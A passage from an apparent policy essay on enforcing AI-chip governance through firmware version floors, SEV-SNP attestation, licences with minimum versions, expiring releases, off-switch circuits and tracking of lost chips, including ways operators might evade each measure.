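That version combines the security version numbers of several pieces of firmware, including the security processor's boot loader and the main processor's microcode. AMD specifies that a processor can compute the keys for its current version and older ones, but not for newer ones. If a governed chip used the same method, release 6 could write "version 7" in a report, but it couldn't sign the report with the version 7 key.

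An AMD report contains four versions. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, explains what a customer should do with each:

| Version in the report | What it means | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The firmware running now | For information only |
| Committed | The oldest firmware the processor will accept | Check that it fixes every flaw that matters |
| Reported | The version whose key signed the report | Find the matching certificate |
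| Launch | The firmware running when the customer's virtual machine started | Check whether the virtual machine has ever run on older firmware |

The committed version is the closest to a floor, because the current one may be provisional. Powell also gives a rule that connects three of the versions:

reported ≤ committed ≤ current

Under this rule, a signature with the version 7 key shows that the processor has committed release 7. An oversight body could reject any report signed with an older key.

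However, a signature with the version 6 key doesn't prove that the chip is out of date. AMD lets the operator keep using an older key after an update so that customers have time to download the new certificates. If the operator of a governed chip did this, the body would have to ask the operator to switch keys and send another report.

AMD also gives operators two options that an oversight body shouldn't accept. An operator can turn off signing, which leaves zeros in the report where the signature should be. A cloud company can also sign with a key derived from a secret that AMD keeps for that company. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the certificates for these keys don't identify the chip. One updated server might then be able to supply the reports for a hundred servers that the operator had never updated.

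This kind of attestation has already failed once. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers combined several flaws to extract the secret behind these keys from the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. With the secret, they could forge a report for any firmware version. AMD fixed the first flaw used in the attack, but that presumably can't help a processor whose secret has already been copied, because the secret is in its fuses. An operator who did this to a governed chip could run release 6 and send genuine-looking reports of release 7, so inspectors would still need to test some of the chips directly.

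### Licences with a minimum version

Attestation can show that a chip is out of date, but it doesn't make anyone update the chip. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are good enough if chips only have to report which rules they follow. If chips have to follow the newest rules, operators need a deadline for updating.

They propose using licences like Petrie's for this. Each licence would state a minimum firmware version and how long the chip may run. The chip would stop if it ran past that time without a new licence, or if its firmware was older than the minimum.

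For example, suppose licences last 90 days. The signers publish release 7 on 1 April, and every licence issued from that day requires it. Three chips are still running release 6:

| Date of the chip's last licence | Licence runs out | Delay after 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 2 April | 1 day |
| 15 February | 16 May | 45 days |
| 31 March | 29 June | 89 days |

If an operator has 10,000 chips with evenly spread renewal dates, the average delay is about 45 days, which allows up to 450,000 chip-days of computing under the old rules. An operator who knew that release 7 was coming could renew every licence on 31 March and get 890,000 chip-days.

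Weekly licences would reduce the average delay to three and a half days, or 35,000 chip-days. They would also require issuing about 520,000 licences a year for those 10,000 chips, instead of about 40,000. Software could do most of this work for connected chips. For data centers that keep their chips off the internet, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a one-way device that could bring in frequent licences without letting any data out.

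An operator could also save licences for later. Four unused 90-day licences would last nearly a year. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

Licences that count clock cycles have a similar weakness, because the count stops when the chip isn't in use. A 90-day licence at 1.7 billion cycles a second allows about 1.3 × 10^16 cycles. If the operator uses the chip only half the time, the licence lasts 180 days. An expiry date would prevent this, but it would require a clock on the chip that the operator can't change.

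A minimum version in a licence is much easier to correct than a floor in fuses. If the oversight body sets the minimum too high by mistake, it can issue new licences with a lower one. It can also choose a different minimum for each chip. If release 8 fails on 300 chips, their licences can require release 7 while the other chips' licences require release 8.

Whoever signs the licences could stop every chip by requiring a release that doesn't exist. But they could already do that by refusing to issue licences, so the minimum version gives them little extra power.

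The main problem is that the policy code checks the minimum version, so an operator who exploits the flaw in release 6's licence check can ignore the minimum too. Licences would therefore move honest operators off release 6, along with dishonest ones who don't know about the flaw. The rest might be detectable because they would stop requesting licences while their chips still used electricity.

The body should also ask for an attested floor of 7 before it issues the next licence. Otherwise, an operator might install release 7 for a trial, collect a licence and return to release 6. This condition would work even if release 6 came out before licences included a minimum version.

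### Releases that expire

Aarne and Petrie put the deadline in the firmware itself, so a chip locks when its release expires, as measured by a clock on the device. They suggest lifetimes of about one month for the first releases, which are likely to have bugs, and longer ones once the firmware is more stable.

If each release lasts three months and needs both signatures, the two parties must agree on a new one about four times a year. Aarne and Petrie point out that a dispute that locked every chip would especially benefit a state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign the next release, which would stop its rivals' chips.

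A second problem is that rollback protection can put a state that updates early at a disadvantage. Suppose release 7 has stricter rules and comes out on 1 April, and release 6 expires on 30 June. One state installs release 7 in the first week, which raises its chips' floors to 7. Another waits until the last day. For almost three months, only the second state can still train AI models under the old rules, because the first can't go back to release 6.

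Attestation would at least expose the delay. The two states could then update in batches, for example 10% of their chips at a time, and compare attested floors before starting the next batch. Release 7 could also apply its stricter rules only from 1 July, so that nobody lost anything by installing it early. A delayed start wouldn't work for a security fix, because the flaw would stay open until then.

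With several states, a majority could extend the current release during a dispute. Two signers have only two choices:

| Signatures needed to extend release 6 | If the signers can't agree on release 7 | If one signer secretly wants to keep release 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Either signer's | Chips keep running release 6 | It can extend release 6 alone |
| Both signers' | Chips lock when release 6 expires | It needs the other signer's help |

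In the first case, the chipmaker could sign release 7 in public and quietly give a favoured customer an extension for release 6. The oversight body, or an official with access to its key, could do the same for a member state. The extension would work only on chips that had never started release 7, because any chip that had already raised its floor to 7 would refuse release 6.

Aarne and Petrie's signing devices, which number everything they sign, could block such an extension. With a chipmaker and an oversight body, they might work as follows:

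1. Both parties sign release 7, which replaces release 6 on 1 July. The chipmaker's signing device records this as signature 41.
2. The chipmaker secretly asks the device to extend release 6 until 30 September.
3. The device finds that the extension overlaps with release 7 and refuses to sign it.

Numbering the signatures wouldn't be enough without the refusal. A chip in a secret data center would receive the extension but not signature 41, so it couldn't detect a conflict. The numbers would help only if the parties regularly compared complete lists. If the chipmaker could show signatures 41 and 43 but not 42, the oversight body would know that a signature was missing.

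The oversight body would also have to trust the chipmaker's signing device. A chipmaker is unusually well placed to build one with a back door, or to keep a copy of the key elsewhere. Both parties should therefore inspect the device and watch it create the key. They would need a backup in case it broke, and the backup would have to have a record of everything the first device had signed. Otherwise, the chipmaker could sign release 7 on one device and the extension on the other.

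A strict ban on overlaps would also block some reasonable extensions. If release 8 crashes on 300 chips, those chips need to stay on release 7 for longer while the others move to release 8. The devices could allow an extension that lists those 300 chips by identifier and is signed by both parties.

Requiring both signatures for every extension is simpler and would prevent either party from extending a release in secret, but either party could then let the chips lock by refusing to sign. Letting expired chips fall back to a permanent, more restrictive release might make extensions unnecessary, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions. They also doubt that major states would accept an indefinite loss of the ability to do advanced AI research.

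Licences with a minimum version therefore look more practical for two signers than expiring releases. The oversight body could renew the licences without asking the chipmaker, and a dispute over new firmware wouldn't stop chips that already had a good release.

### Off-switches that ignore the firmware version

All these deadlines depend on firmware that may have flaws. The security blocks proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would avoid this. Each is a small circuit that controls something the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

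1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It creates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring and adds to its allowance.
5. It counts down as the chip works and blocks its part of the chip at zero.

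Loading release 4 wouldn't help an operator here, because the circuits would still need licences. Replaceable firmware might carry the messages between the circuits and the owner, but if it failed to deliver a licence, the chip would stop. An operator also couldn't stockpile licences, since each one works with only one random number. If someone unplugged the chip to smuggle it, the allowance would return to zero.

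The paper estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100. The private key could be split among several parties so that, for example, a chipmaker and an oversight body would both have to approve each licence. Either could then stop the chips by refusing, as with expiring releases.

The circuits can't detect which firmware the chip is running. A chip with a valid licence could still use release 6 to break a more detailed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The authoriser could deal with this by asking for an attested version floor along with the random numbers, so the signers would still need a floor.

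They would also have to wait for new chips. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches and remote attestation good enough for governance as still needing research and development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in advanced AI development, counting from when a chipmaker starts work on the hardware. Chips with off-switches would probably take about as long.

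### Chips that are offline or reported lost

A chip doesn't need an internet connection to receive a licence or prove its floor. An inspector could bring in a random number on paper and leave with the signed reports. An AMD report is only about a kilobyte, so a military site could examine it before letting it out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends a similar mix of periodic reauthorisation, attestation when a connection is available, and inspections.

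Some older chips can't attest, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that such chips will stay in use for a long time. If they have rollback protection, an inspector can test the floor by trying to start release 6, which a chip with a floor of 7 will refuse to run. If 1% of an operator's chips still had the old floor, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). The inspector would have to choose the chips, and each test would interrupt the chip's work.

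None of this helps if the operator says that the chip is gone. Aarne and Petrie warn that an operator could report chips as lost in transit and move them to a secret data center. The regulator can refuse to license them again, but what happens next depends on what was on the chip:

| Missing chip | How long its holder can use it |
|---|---|
| Runs release 4, and its boot ROM checks only the chipmaker's signature | As long as the chip works |
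| Runs release 6, which has a flawed licence check | As long as the chip works, if the holder knows the flaw |
| Runs release 7 and needs licences | Until its licences run out |
| Runs release 7, which has an expiry date | Until that date, if the holder can't change the clock |
| Has off-switch circuits | Until the allowance runs out or the chip loses power |

The holder of a chip with release 7 could also put it in storage and wait. If, two years later, a researcher finds a way round release 7's licence check, the signers will raise the floor to 8 on every chip they can reach. The stored chip will still have a floor of 7, so its holder can use the flaw. An expiry date would help only if the chip's clock kept running in storage, or if the chip refused to start without a new signed message giving the date.

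The signers therefore have to keep count of the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists chip tracking and on-site inspections among the ways to verify an agreement, and describes setting a threshold for the amount of computing power that could make a violation possible. A few missing chips would be far below any threshold meant for large training runs. But if an agreement covered 10 million chips and operators reported 1% of them lost each year, that would be 100,000 chips a year, about as many as a leading developer uses to train a system.
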